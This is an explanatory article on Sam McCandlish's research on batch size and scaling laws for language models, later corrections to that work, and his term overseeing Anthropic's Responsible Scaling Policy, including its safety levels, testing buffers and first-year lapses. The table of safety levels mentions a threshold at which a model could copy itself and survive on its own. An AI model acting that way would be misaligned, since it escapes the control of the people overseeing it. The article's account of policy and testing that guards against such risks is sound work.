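# Sam McCandlish: his work on scaling laws and his part in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

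## Who is Sam McCandlish, and what did he first show about training AI models?

Sam McCandlish is a theoretical physicist who turned to AI research and co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. He studied physics at Brandeis University and at Stanford, then joined OpenAI as a Fellow, on a programme that brought people from other fields into machine learning. He stayed on as a research lead on the safety team. Most researchers know him for two papers from those years: a 2018 study of batch size, on which he was first author, and the 2020 paper on scaling laws for language models, which he wrote with Jared Kaplan and others.

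At Anthropic he became chief technology officer, and for a time he was also Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who makes sure the company carries out its policy on catastrophic risks. In October 2025 Rahul Patil joined from the payments company Stripe as chief technology officer, and McCandlish became chief architect. According to Anthropic, he continues to lead pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of text. He also took on research productivity and the infrastructure for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. Patil took over engineering, including product, security and the supply of computing power.

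Pretraining at that scale means spreading one job over thousands of chips. The 2018 paper is about how many chips a job can use before adding more stops being worthwhile.

### Loss, gradient, batch and compute

A neural network is a very long formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training starts with random values and repeatedly adjusts them to lower the loss, a number that measures how bad the model's output is. For a language model, the loss measures how badly it predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). The gradient is the direction in which changing the parameters raises the loss fastest. Each training step therefore moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction, and the learning rate sets how far.

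Computing the exact gradient would mean going through all the data for every step, so the training program uses a sample, called a batch. It computes the gradient for each example in the batch and averages the results. The batch size is the number of examples or tokens in the batch.

Compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that training takes. Each example takes about the same amount, so compute grows with the number of examples processed, which is the batch size times the number of steps. Steps must run one after another because each starts from the parameters the last one produced, but the examples within a batch can be processed at the same time on different chips. A bigger batch therefore shortens training time if it reduces the number of steps.

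By 2018 researchers had trained image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with batches as big as 64,000 images. OpenAI's agents for the video game Dota 2 learned from batches of more than a million moments of play. Nobody had a good explanation for why batches could be so much larger for Dota 2, and people chose batch sizes by trial and error.

### From a noisy gradient to a trade-off curve

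In *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018), McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei proposed that one easily measured statistic predicts the largest useful batch size. They wrote the paper with the OpenAI team that built the Dota agents.

Their argument starts from the noise in gradient estimates. Let G be the true gradient, averaged over all the data, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the single-example gradients, which measures how widely they scatter around G. The average gradient over a batch of B examples equals G in expectation and has covariance Σ/B, so a batch ten times larger cuts the variance to a tenth. An estimate from a tiny batch is mostly noise. Once batches are huge, two different batches give almost the same gradient, so doubling the batch size doubles the computation but barely improves the estimate.

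To put a price on the noise, the authors approximate the loss near the current parameters θ by a quadratic:

L(θ − εV) ≈ L(θ) − ε GᵀV + ½ ε² VᵀHV

Here V is the direction of the move, ε is the step size, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves. The middle term is the drop in loss from moving downhill. The last term is the penalty for going too far, since the slope changes along the way. If V is the exact gradient G, the best step size is ε_max = |G|²/(GᵀHG).

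Now put the noisy batch gradient in place of V and average over all the batches that might have come up:

expected loss = L(θ) − ε|G|² + ½ ε² (GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B)

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The gain is unchanged, but the penalty has a new term that shrinks as the batch grows. Minimising over ε gives a shorter best step:

ε_opt = ε_max / (1 + B_noise/B), with B_noise = tr(HΣ)/(GᵀHG)

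The improvement in loss from one step shrinks by the same factor, 1 + B_noise/B, where B_noise is the gradient noise scale. A batch equal to the noise scale makes 50% of the progress per step that a perfect gradient would make. A batch one tenth that size makes 9%, and a batch ten times that size makes 91%.

The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter, which puts it out of reach for a large model. If the loss curved equally in every direction, H would cancel and leave a simpler ratio:

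B_simple = tr(Σ)/|G|²

McCandlish and colleagues call that assumption unrealistic but use the simple form anyway, because measuring it takes almost no extra computation. The squared length of a batch gradient is on average |G|² + tr(Σ)/B, so measuring it at two batch sizes gives two equations for two unknowns. A parallel training run already produces gradients at both sizes. Suppose ten chips each handle 100 examples. If the squared length is 11 on a single chip and 2 after averaging the gradients across all ten, then |G|² is 1, tr(Σ) is 1,000 and the simple noise scale is 1,000.

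All of this concerns a single step. Adding up over a whole run, the authors arrive at a relation between the number of steps S and the number of examples E that a model needs to reach a given loss:

(S/S_min − 1)(E/E_min − 1) = 1

S_min is the fewest training steps that could reach the target performance, using batches of unlimited size. E_min is the fewest training examples that could reach it, using very small batches. The critical batch size is E_min/S_min. Researchers find it by training at many batch sizes and fitting this curve to the results. The theory implies that the critical batch size should roughly equal the noise scale, suitably averaged over training.

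Take a task with a critical batch size of 10,000 and an S_min of 1,000 steps, which makes E_min 10 million examples.

| Batch size | Steps | Examples processed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11,000 | 11 million |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 20 million |
| 100,000 | 1,100 | 110 million |

Raising the batch size from 1,000 to 10,000 cuts the number of training steps by a factor of 5.5 and uses less than twice the compute. Another tenfold increase saves 900 more steps but multiplies the compute by 5.5. At the critical batch size, a run takes exactly twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum compute.

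### The measurements, from MNIST to Dota 2

For most tasks, the authors trained models at a wide range of batch sizes, searched for the best learning rate at each, and recorded how many steps and examples the runs needed to reach fixed levels of performance. They fitted the curve to these records to get the critical batch size. They measured the noise scale from a single well-tuned run. The table gives both values, averaged over training, in images, tokens or game frames.

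| Task | Critical batch size | Simple noise scale |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 200 | 900 |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 500 | 4,000 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 900 | 2,000 |
| ImageNet | 15,000 | 30,000 |
| Autoencoder on SVHN | 40 | 2 |
| Variational autoencoder on SVHN | 200 | 10 |
| Billion Word (language) | 100,000 | 150,000 |
| Atari, seven games | 400–8,000 | 1,000–20,000 |
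| Dota 2, one against one | 3,000,000 | 300,000 |
| Dota 2, five against five | over 8,000,000 (estimate) | 24,000,000 |

The paper claims that the noise scale predicts the critical batch size to within an order of magnitude, across tasks whose critical batch sizes span about six orders of magnitude. The results support this for the classifiers, the language model and Atari. The prediction is worse for the two autoencoders, which are networks that learn to reproduce images. Their noise scale is a twentieth of the measured value. The ratio of prediction to measurement runs from 0.05 for the autoencoders to 8 for the SVHN classifier, a wider spread than the "about an order of magnitude" that the paper's discussion allows. The authors say they have no explanation for the pattern. They lacked the resources to fit a curve for the five-player Dota game, so the table lists the batch size the Dota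 team was using as a lower bound.

The curve did better than the statistic and fitted most of the runs well, although some Atari games departed from it at very small batch sizes.

The noise scale grows during training, often by a factor of ten or more, because the average gradient shrinks as the loss falls while the variation in gradients between examples stays about the same. It does not depend much on model size. In tests with three sizes of LSTM, an older type of language model, the noise scale was about the same at equal loss, and the bigger networks reached higher values only because they reached lower losses.

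The noise scale does depend on the learning rate, so a measurement from a badly tuned run is of little use. The authors call the ratio of learning rate to batch size the "temperature". When they cut it by a factor of 16 in the middle of a run, the noise scale rose about 16-fold, then fell back once they restored the settings.

McCandlish and colleagues acknowledge the theory's "many unfounded assumptions". It covers only the next training step, and the best next step may not be part of the best overall run. Real loss surfaces curve far more sharply in some directions than in others, so parameters swing back and forth along the steep ones and B_simple can be inaccurate. The quadratic approximation leaves out higher-order terms. The argument also applies only to the loss on training data, not to performance on unseen data.

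### What language-model pretraining has shown since

Labs quickly adopted the idea. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) points out that OpenAI's technical report on GPT-3, its 2020 language model, mentions the noise scale. But the 2018 tests included only one language dataset and no transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models since.

In *Power Lines*, a study from the chip maker Cerebras, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) found that the trade-off curve also fits transformer pretraining well at several model sizes and loss targets. It is inaccurate for small batches, though. The formula predicts that smaller batches never need more data, but a 610-million-parameter model did best at 252 sequences per batch and slightly worse at 63, even after tuning.

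Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, report a more serious failure of the 2018 formula. Many developers now warm the learning rate up, hold it constant for most of the run and lower it only at the end. Zhou and colleagues found that in the constant phase, small batches need less data than large ones to reach a moderate loss but more to reach a low one, so the loss curves cross, which the 2018 formula rules out. They replace it with a three-part function that gives, for each target loss, the minimum batch size that can reach it and the optimal one that uses the least data. However, they fitted this function to runs that all shared one learning rate, whereas the 2018 theory assumes the best learning rate for each batch size. Some of the crossing may therefore come from small batches being trained with a learning rate too high for their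 noisier gradients.

Later work suggests that the critical batch size grows with the amount of training data, rather than with falling loss, which was the 2018 explanation. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters and varied model size and data separately. With the amount of data fixed, the critical batch size barely rose with model size (as its 0.087th power), even though the larger models reached lower losses. With model size fixed, it rose clearly as data increased. Bergsma and colleagues found that it grows roughly as the square root of the number of training tokens, so four times the data allows about twice the batch size. The two groups got nearly the same exponent despite using different datasets, learning-rate schedules and definitions, which is good evidence that the amount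 of data causes the growth.

The definitions matter when comparing numbers. McCandlish and colleagues define the critical batch size as the point where a run needs twice the minimum data, while Zhang and colleagues set it at a 20% overhead. On the 2018 curve, Zhang's definition gives a batch about a fifth as large, so the critical batch size in the example above would be near 2,000 instead of 10,000.

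The claim that the noise scale predicts the critical batch size has fared worst. Merrill and colleagues, at the Allen Institute for AI, measured the critical batch size directly on two of the institute's open OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They took saved copies from various points in training, trained each for another 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes, and looked for the largest batch whose loss stayed within 0.01 of the smaller ones. That size began near zero, rose quickly and levelled off around 4,096 documents, or about 17 million tokens. The simple noise scale, computed with the 2018 method, was several orders of magnitude too low, and for the larger model it did not follow the same trend. Merrill and colleagues blame the derivation's assumptions that curvature is equal in all directions and that training uses plain gradient descent. Language models instead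 use Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step.

A gap of that size partly reflects what they chose to measure. Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenGNS*, argue that a batch from which the loss can recover is closer to the largest stable batch than to the point where efficiency starts to drop. Their dataset covers 433 training runs on image classifiers, language models of up to 1 billion parameters and image generators. They found that the noise scale broadly tracked the critical batch size, but was too low for the generative models and too high for the classifiers. For language models, the shortfall was much smaller than on OLMo. In the 2018 results, the noise scale had also been too low for autoencoders and too high for classifiers. Aach and colleagues suggest that uneven curvature causes these errors. In language, that unevenness could arise because a few tokens are very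 common and most are rare.

They also confirmed that, in well-tuned transformer training runs, the noise scale at a given loss doesn't depend on batch size and depends only slightly on model size. Researchers can therefore estimate a large model's noise scale using a small model, which takes less compute to train. Most of their results come from one random seed per setting, and their largest models are small by current standards.

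*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) treats the simple noise scale as a useful intuition for where returns start to diminish, not as an exact estimator, which seems about right. The concept of a critical batch size has spread further than the statistic. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) applies the concept to the reinforcement learning of language models, with the same half-efficiency point.

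If the useful batch size rises during training, the batch should rise with it, and this has become more important over time. McCandlish and colleagues calculated that the batch size should follow the square root of the noise scale. They predicted a gain of only about 4% for their SVHN classifier and saw somewhat more. Merrill and colleagues started the 1-billion-parameter OLMo at 1,024 documents per batch and doubled that twice, at 168 billion and 503 billion tokens. The run took 43% fewer steps than one that stayed at 1,024, and its final loss was slightly lower (2.543 against 2.549). A run at 4,096 throughout took 75% fewer steps, but its final loss of 2.551 was slightly higher than either.

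Large developers already increase the batch size during training. According to *LIBRA* (2026), Meta's Llama 3 went from 4 million to 16 million tokens per batch in two doublings, MiniMax-01 went from 16 million to 128 million, and DeepSeek-V3 went from 3,072 to 15,360 sequences per batch over its first 469 billion tokens. Engineers still tune these schedules by hand for each model.

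## What did the 2020 scaling laws say, and which parts have held up?

The 2018 work on batch size dealt with how to spread a training run over many chips. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues studied whether to train a large model on a modest amount of text or a smaller one on much more. They trained many transformers and measured how the loss depends on parameters, data and compute. According to the paper's note on contributions, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish led the research, while colleagues ran the LSTM experiments, wrote the fast transformer code and built the datasets. The note does not separate the two leaders' work, so no particular result can be credited to McCandlish alone.

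The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and trained on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of WebText2, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Most runs used 250,000 steps, batches of 524,288 tokens, and a learning rate that rose for the first 3,000 steps (the warmup) and then fell gradually to zero. The parameter counts leave out the embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into lists of numbers, because the trends looked cleaner without them. These training settings and the exclusion of embeddings both caused problems later.

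The shape of the network had little effect on the loss. Among models with the same number of parameters, varying the ratio of width to depth 40-fold changed the loss by only a few percent.

### Three power laws

Size did matter, and in a very regular way. When only one of the three quantities holds a model back, the loss L follows a power law in that quantity:

L(N) = (N_c/N)^0.076

L(D) = (D_c/D)^0.095

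L(C) = (C_c/C)^0.050

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and C the compute, spent as efficiently as possible. The constants N_c, D_c and C_c depend on how the text is split into tokens and have no deeper meaning. The exponents determine how fast the loss falls as N, D or C grows. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, a drop of about 5%.

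| Quantity | Fall in loss from doubling it | Fall in loss from ten times as much | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 5% | 16% | 9,000 times |
| Data | 6% | 20% | 1,500 times |
| Compute | 3% | 11% | 1 million times |

The returns diminish steeply but predictably. The compute trend held over eight orders of magnitude, the parameter trend over six, and the data trend over a little more than two.

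### Correcting for the batch size

The compute law needed an adjustment, because nearly all the runs used the same batch size and many of them wasted compute. Here the authors relied on the trade-off curve from McCandlish and colleagues. They measured the critical batch size at many values of the loss and fitted another power law:

B_crit = 2×10^8 / L^4.8 tokens

The compute that a run would have needed with very small batches is then

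C_min = C / (1 + B/B_crit)

At a loss of 4, the critical batch size is about 270,000 tokens. A batch of 524,288 tokens is almost twice that, so the run used 2.9 times the minimum compute. At a loss of 3, it is about 1.1 million tokens, and the run used only 1.5 times the minimum. Small models finish at higher losses, so correcting to the minimum reduces their compute figures the most.

The formula depends on the loss alone, which the later results of Zhang and colleagues contradict.

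### How to spend a compute budget

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes compute C ≈ 6ND. For a fixed budget, a bigger model must be trained on less data. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as C^0.73, so the amount of data grows as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, the model should be 5.4 times larger but trained on only 1.9 times as many tokens.

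The reason lies in their formula for the loss during training, which adds a term for limited size to a term for limited steps:

L(N, S) = (N_c/N)^0.077 + (S_c/S_min)^0.76

Here S_min is the number of training steps after a similar batch-size correction. The second term shrinks quickly as training goes on, while the first shrinks slowly as models grow. The most efficient use of compute is therefore to train a very large model and stop when its loss is about 10% above the value it would eventually reach. Compared with training a smaller model to within 2% of its final loss, this reaches the same loss with a model 2.7 times as large but 65% less compute. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" concluded that "big models may be more important than big data."

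"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also points out that its laws cannot all hold forever. Because training data grows so slowly as compute increases, the compute law eventually predicts a lower loss than the data law allows. The paper estimates that this happens at around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten, and suggests that language models might reach their maximum performance there.

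### The Chinchilla correction

The advice on how to split compute between model size and data did not hold up. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. They estimated the best model size in three ways: taking the lowest loss any run had reached at each level of compute, varying model size at fixed compute to find the lowest loss, and fitting a formula to all the runs. By these estimates, the best model size grows as compute to the power of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 respectively, so model size and data should grow at about the same rate.

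| Increase in compute | 2020 advice: model size | 2020 advice: data | 2022 advice: each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.4 times | 1.9 times | 3.2 times |
| 100 times | 29 times | 3.5 times | 10 times |
| 1,000 times | 155 times | 6.5 times | 32 times |

They tested this against Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. They used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a large range of tasks, scoring more than 7 percentage points higher on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. It also beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens.

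Their formula shows where Gopher fell short:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which remains however good the model is, because text is never fully predictable. With the published constants, E is 1.69. Gopher's limited size adds 0.05 and its limited data adds 0.22, for a total of 1.97. Chinchilla's smaller size adds 0.09, but its data adds only 0.14, for a total of 1.92.

In hindsight, the contradiction between the 2020 paper's data and compute laws looks like a sign of a problem with how it divided compute between model size and data. If data grows as C^0.5, where C is compute, the data law allows the loss to fall as C^−0.0475, which is so close to the compute law's C^−0.050 that the contradiction nearly disappears.

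### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule. The 2020 runs lowered the learning rate over about 130 billion tokens, so it had barely dropped when the loss was measured early in a run. That loss was higher than a properly scheduled short run would have reached, which made training on less data look worse than it is.

That explanation turned out to be mostly wrong. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the 2020 set-up and then changed one thing at a time, using more than 900 training runs on two datasets. Their initial exponent matched the 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues had found before the batch-size correction.

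| Set-up | Exponent for model size (RefinedWeb) | Exponent for model size (OpenWebText2) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 recipe | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Also counting the last layer's compute | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Also shortening the warmup | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Also fitting the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tuning the optimiser instead, with no decay | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The last layer turns the network's internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving this layer out of the count underestimates compute by roughly 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest. The warmup lasted 1.57 billion tokens, longer than the whole ideal run for some small models, so those models had to train past their ideal length before they learned efficiently. The fixed batch size of half a million tokens also gave the small models only a few hundred steps. These problems all shrink as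 models grow, so each one changed the slope of the trend. Learning-rate decay lowers the loss but barely changes the best split of compute between model size and data.

In another test, Porian and colleagues kept their tuned optimiser settings but put back the faulty compute count and the long warmup. They got an exponent of 0.72, very near the published 0.73. So the batch-size correction, which drew on McCandlish's earlier work, seems to have worked, and the rest of the error came from the compute count and the warmup.

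Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute more of the gap to how parameters were counted. They used Chinchilla's formula to simulate training curves for models in the 2020 size range, and left out the embedding parameters. This raised the exponent from about 0.5 to between 0.74 and 0.78. When they trained tiny real models, the exponent was 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without embeddings. Their simulation includes models of under a thousand parameters, in which embeddings far outnumber the other parameters, while Porian and colleagues started at 5 million. That may be why counting explains nearly the whole gap in Pearce and Song's study but only part of it in Porian's.

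Chinchilla's numbers also needed correction. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, disputed the fitted constants and confidence intervals of Chinchilla's third method. Its corrected constants raise that method's exponent from 0.46 to 0.51, closer to the exponents from the other two methods. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that Chinchilla's main results hold despite sizable errors in the parameter counts.

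### Images, maths and code

Before the correction was published, McCandlish and Kaplan led a second study, *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020), which extended the laws beyond text. The team trained transformers on images, video, captioned pictures and generated maths problems. The loss again followed a power law, plus a constant for the irreducible loss. The earlier language paper had left out that constant because its models' loss showed no sign of levelling off.

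The best model size grew as roughly C^0.7 in every domain, which surprised the authors. This is weaker support for the 2020 advice than it looks, because the study could have repeated the same mistake. Porian and colleagues point out that it counted compute the same way and used the same long warmup.

After pretraining on images, the models learned to classify photographs. Their error rate kept falling as the models got larger, even where the pretraining loss had nearly stopped improving, so very small reductions in loss can still carry useful information.

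Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, asked how much pretraining on text helps a model learn Python. McCandlish oversaw the work. They compared models trained on Python alone with models that had first learned from text and then received further training on Python, called fine-tuning. The measure was D_T, the extra Python a model starting from scratch would have needed to catch up:

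D_T = k · D_F^0.18 · N^0.38

D_F is the amount of fine-tuning data and k is a constant. For a 40-million-parameter model fine-tuned on 300,000 characters, pretraining was worth roughly 1,000 times the fine-tuning data. Because the second exponent is about twice the first, making the model ten times larger helps about as much as collecting 100 times as much Python data.

The law applies only when fine-tuning data is scarce. When Python data was plentiful, small pretrained models did worse than small models trained from scratch. The experiments also covered only one target, Python, and used settings tuned for English text.

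### What survives in current practice

Developers still train small models, fit a curve to the results and extrapolate to the large model. The usual rule of thumb from Chinchilla is about 20 tokens per parameter, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this minimises the loss only for a fixed training budget. Small models cost less to run, which matters when a model will answer many questions, so many developers train them on far more data than this rule suggests. Kaplan and colleagues had already calculated that a model at 0.6 times the ideal size needs only 20% more training compute to reach the same loss.

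One piece of the 2020 paper has come back. Its formula for size and data together was

L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D

where α_N and α_D are the exponents for parameters and data. The outer power makes the benefit of more data depend on the size of the model. Chinchilla's formula adds two separate terms, so the benefit of more data is the same for every model. At Meta, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that this is wrong at the extremes, where a model has very little or very much data for its size. They put an outer power back into Chinchilla's formula. On their own set of runs, the average error for much larger models fell from 5.2% to 0.7%. On a second set it fell only from 2.5% to 2.3%.

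The idea of coupling model size and data has held up better than the original equation. In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026), the 2020 formula predicted worse than Chinchilla's when the ratio of tokens to parameters differed from the ratios in the runs used for fitting. The best ratio is also unsettled. Videau and colleagues calculate that their formula and Chinchilla's give optimal ratios that differ 100-fold at the compute of frontier models.

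In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) make a more basic complaint, that the laws "have yet to fully deliver" cheap experiments, and they blame poor tuning. Using models of 4 to 34 million parameters, they found no visible law when they tried four combinations of settings at each size, and an accurate one when they tried 256. Larger models are less sensitive to these settings. Porian and colleagues similarly found that untuned small models bent the curve in the 2020 runs. Lourie and colleagues also report that the way of counting parameters makes little difference, but they were testing whether a law fits, not how it would divide a compute budget.

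### Predicting loss and predicting abilities

All these laws predict the average loss over every token in the test text. Only a few of those tokens depend on any one skill, so a model can learn to multiply without visibly changing the average. Most tests of a skill also mark each answer as either right or wrong. The probability of the right answer can rise steadily for a long time, but the score jumps only when that answer becomes more likely than any wrong one.

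The jump is sharper for problems with several steps. Suppose a problem has ten steps, all of which must be right. A model that gets each step right half the time solves it about once in a thousand attempts. At 90% per step it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 90% of the time.

Kaplan and colleagues warned of this in 2020, writing that smooth gains in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability". According to the contributions note in Henighan and colleagues, McCandlish then analysed an example of this, how question-answering develops in language models. The test was whether GPT-3 models of different sizes could name the first and second presidents of the United States. The smallest gave the right names almost no probability. Larger ones answered "George Washington" to both questions, and only the largest got both right. The loss on the correct answer improved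 smoothly as the models grew.

Later tests on many tasks confirm the problem. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes 28 tasks where performance did not follow the loss in a simple way. On some, performance got worse as the loss improved, and on others it stayed flat and then jumped. Only 39% of tasks scaled reliably, according to the summary in Lourie and colleagues. Under controlled conditions, however, accuracy often follows a simple power law in compute, according to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026). Abilities that appear suddenly are still hard to predict because, as *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) explains, performance looks the same at all the smaller sizes.

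Loss is still useful for comparing models. Lourie and colleagues cite evidence that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even when their sizes and designs differ. But someone has to test one of those models to learn what the abilities are.

Reinforcement learning has brought a different kind of scaling law, which predicts the score on a set of tasks directly. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) uses an S-shaped curve:

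R(C) = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R_0 is the starting score, A is the ceiling, and C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain. B sets how steeply the score rises. Curves fitted to the early part of training closely matched the final scores. They also showed that a method that leads at low compute can have a lower ceiling and fall behind at higher compute.

*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) keeps more of the 2020 approach, using power laws for the best model size, batch size and learning rate at each level of compute. The shape of the score curve is still in dispute. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that most training runs end long before the ceiling is visible, so a straight line against the logarithm of compute may fit as well as a curve that levels off. Both shapes fitted the observed scores almost perfectly.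 Their forecasts were reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics, but less reliable in coding and planning.

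## What did he do as the officer in charge of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy?

McCandlish was the executive in charge of carrying out Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) from September 2023 to October 2024, roughly its first year. Anthropic built the policy around tests of what each model can do, which people cannot learn from scaling laws for the loss.

### How the policy arose

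The founders described the policy's origins in *Building Anthropic*, a conversation recorded by the company. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said that he and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano first discussed the idea in late 2022. They initially considered a single cap, which would stop scaling at some point until researchers had solved certain safety problems. Setting one cap and later lifting it seemed strange, so they moved to a series of thresholds, each with its own tests and stricter safeguards. They also thought rival companies would be less likely to adopt a scheme that came from Anthropic, so Christiano set out to design one independently while Anthropic worked out how its own would operate.

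Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, named "Dario and Paul and Sam and Jared" among the many people who worked on the policy's big ideas and principles. Her remark is the best evidence that McCandlish helped shape the policy, but it doesn't connect him with any particular part of it.

### How version 1.0 worked

Version 1.0 of the policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023), covers only catastrophic risks, meaning events on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by a model. Its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level pairs a degree of dangerous capability with safeguards for storing the model and letting people use it.

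| Level | What the model can do | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing that could cause a catastrophe, like a chess program or a 2018 language model | None |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous abilities, too unreliable to be of practical use (Claude 2, the model of the time) | Security against opportunistic attackers, rules on use, training to refuse harmful requests |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows early signs of being able to copy itself and survive on its own | Security that most non-state attackers are unlikely to defeat; no release until experts have tried and failed to get catastrophic help from the model |
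| ASL-4 | For Anthropic to define before it trained an ASL-3 model | For Anthropic to define later |

Anthropic promised to test for the next level's abilities every three months and each time a model's effective compute had grown fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the compute a model would have needed if training methods had not improved. The company estimates it by tracking how capabilities scale, using a measure such as the loss on test text.

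This part of the policy relies on the kind of research McCandlish had done at OpenAI, and the page that defines effective compute links to the 2020 scaling-laws paper. By that paper's compute law, a fourfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 7%. If a better training method lowered the loss as much on the same hardware, it would also count as a fourfold increase in effective compute, and Anthropic would have to run the tests. Nothing on record shows that McCandlish wrote this part.

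Because a model can change a lot between two tests, Anthropic designed the tests to trip early. It aimed for a sixfold buffer in effective compute between the point where a test trips and the point where the model becomes dangerous. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, so the test trips at 100. A model that doesn't trip the test at 99 units is tested again at 396, and the test trips there, before the model is dangerous. With only a threefold buffer, the test would trip at 200. A model could then be tested at 199 without tripping it and not be tested again until 796, when it would already be dangerous.

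If a model triggered a test and the next level's safeguards were ready, training could continue. If they weren't ready, Anthropic had to pause and check whether the test had been too strict. If it had, Anthropic could write a new one, but the board of directors had to approve the change before training resumed. If the model was in fact close to the next level, training had to wait for the safeguards. If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would lock down its weights (the trained parameters) and executives would consider deleting them. The company also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause.

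### The officer's duties and the reporting line

Under version 1.0, the officer had to make sure Anthropic kept these promises. Every quarter the officer had to report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that selects some of the directors. The officer had to include any shortcomings in these reports and report serious failures immediately.

Little public information exists about how McCandlish did the job. Anthropic later said he "oversaw the RSP's initial implementation". In that period the company assessed Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found its models still far enough from the thresholds to keep them all at ASL-2. By Anthropic's account, therefore, the pause rule was not triggered during his term. A 2024 progress report, *Anthropic reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*, described a clear written policy as "extremely valuable" for setting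 priorities.

McCandlish was also the default recipient of reports that Anthropic was breaking the policy. Version 1.0 required a channel for these reports only by the time the company reached ASL-3, but the channel was running by mid-2024, when every model was still at ASL-2. An employee said that year that staff could write anonymously through an outside company's website, attach documents, and log in later with a random password to exchange messages. They could do this from a personal device or even after leaving Anthropic. Anonymity doesn't help much if only one person could have known about the problem, and for that case the employee could point only to the company's promise not to retaliate.

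Anyone who didn't trust McCandlish with a report could send it to the board, where Daniela Amodei handled these reports. She is the chief executive's sister, which made it awkward for her to receive complaints about him. When critics raised this, the employee agreed to suggest adding another director.

### The first-year lapses and the handover

Anthropic replaced the policy with version 2.0 on 15 October 2024, after its first review of how well it had followed the old one. In Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the company admitted a small number of lapses and judged that all of them posed "minimal risk" to the safety of its models. The policy's web page, which Anthropic (2026) still maintains, lists four:

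- The most recent tests finished three days after the three-month deadline.
- Staff replaced the placeholder tests of autonomy with ones they considered better, but did not update the policy, as one reading of it required.
- Some tests left out standard ways of getting the best out of a model, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
- In one area, staff had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer.

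The three days hardly matter, but without the missing techniques a model can look less capable than it is, though Anthropic thought a large underestimate unlikely. The buffer seems the most serious of the four, and the announcement did not mention it. Testing at fourfold intervals is safe only if the buffer is larger than fourfold. Anthropic said it had no technique for confidently predicting the buffer, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered this acceptable while capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. But research on scaling laws had already shown that some abilities appear suddenly even when the loss falls smoothly.

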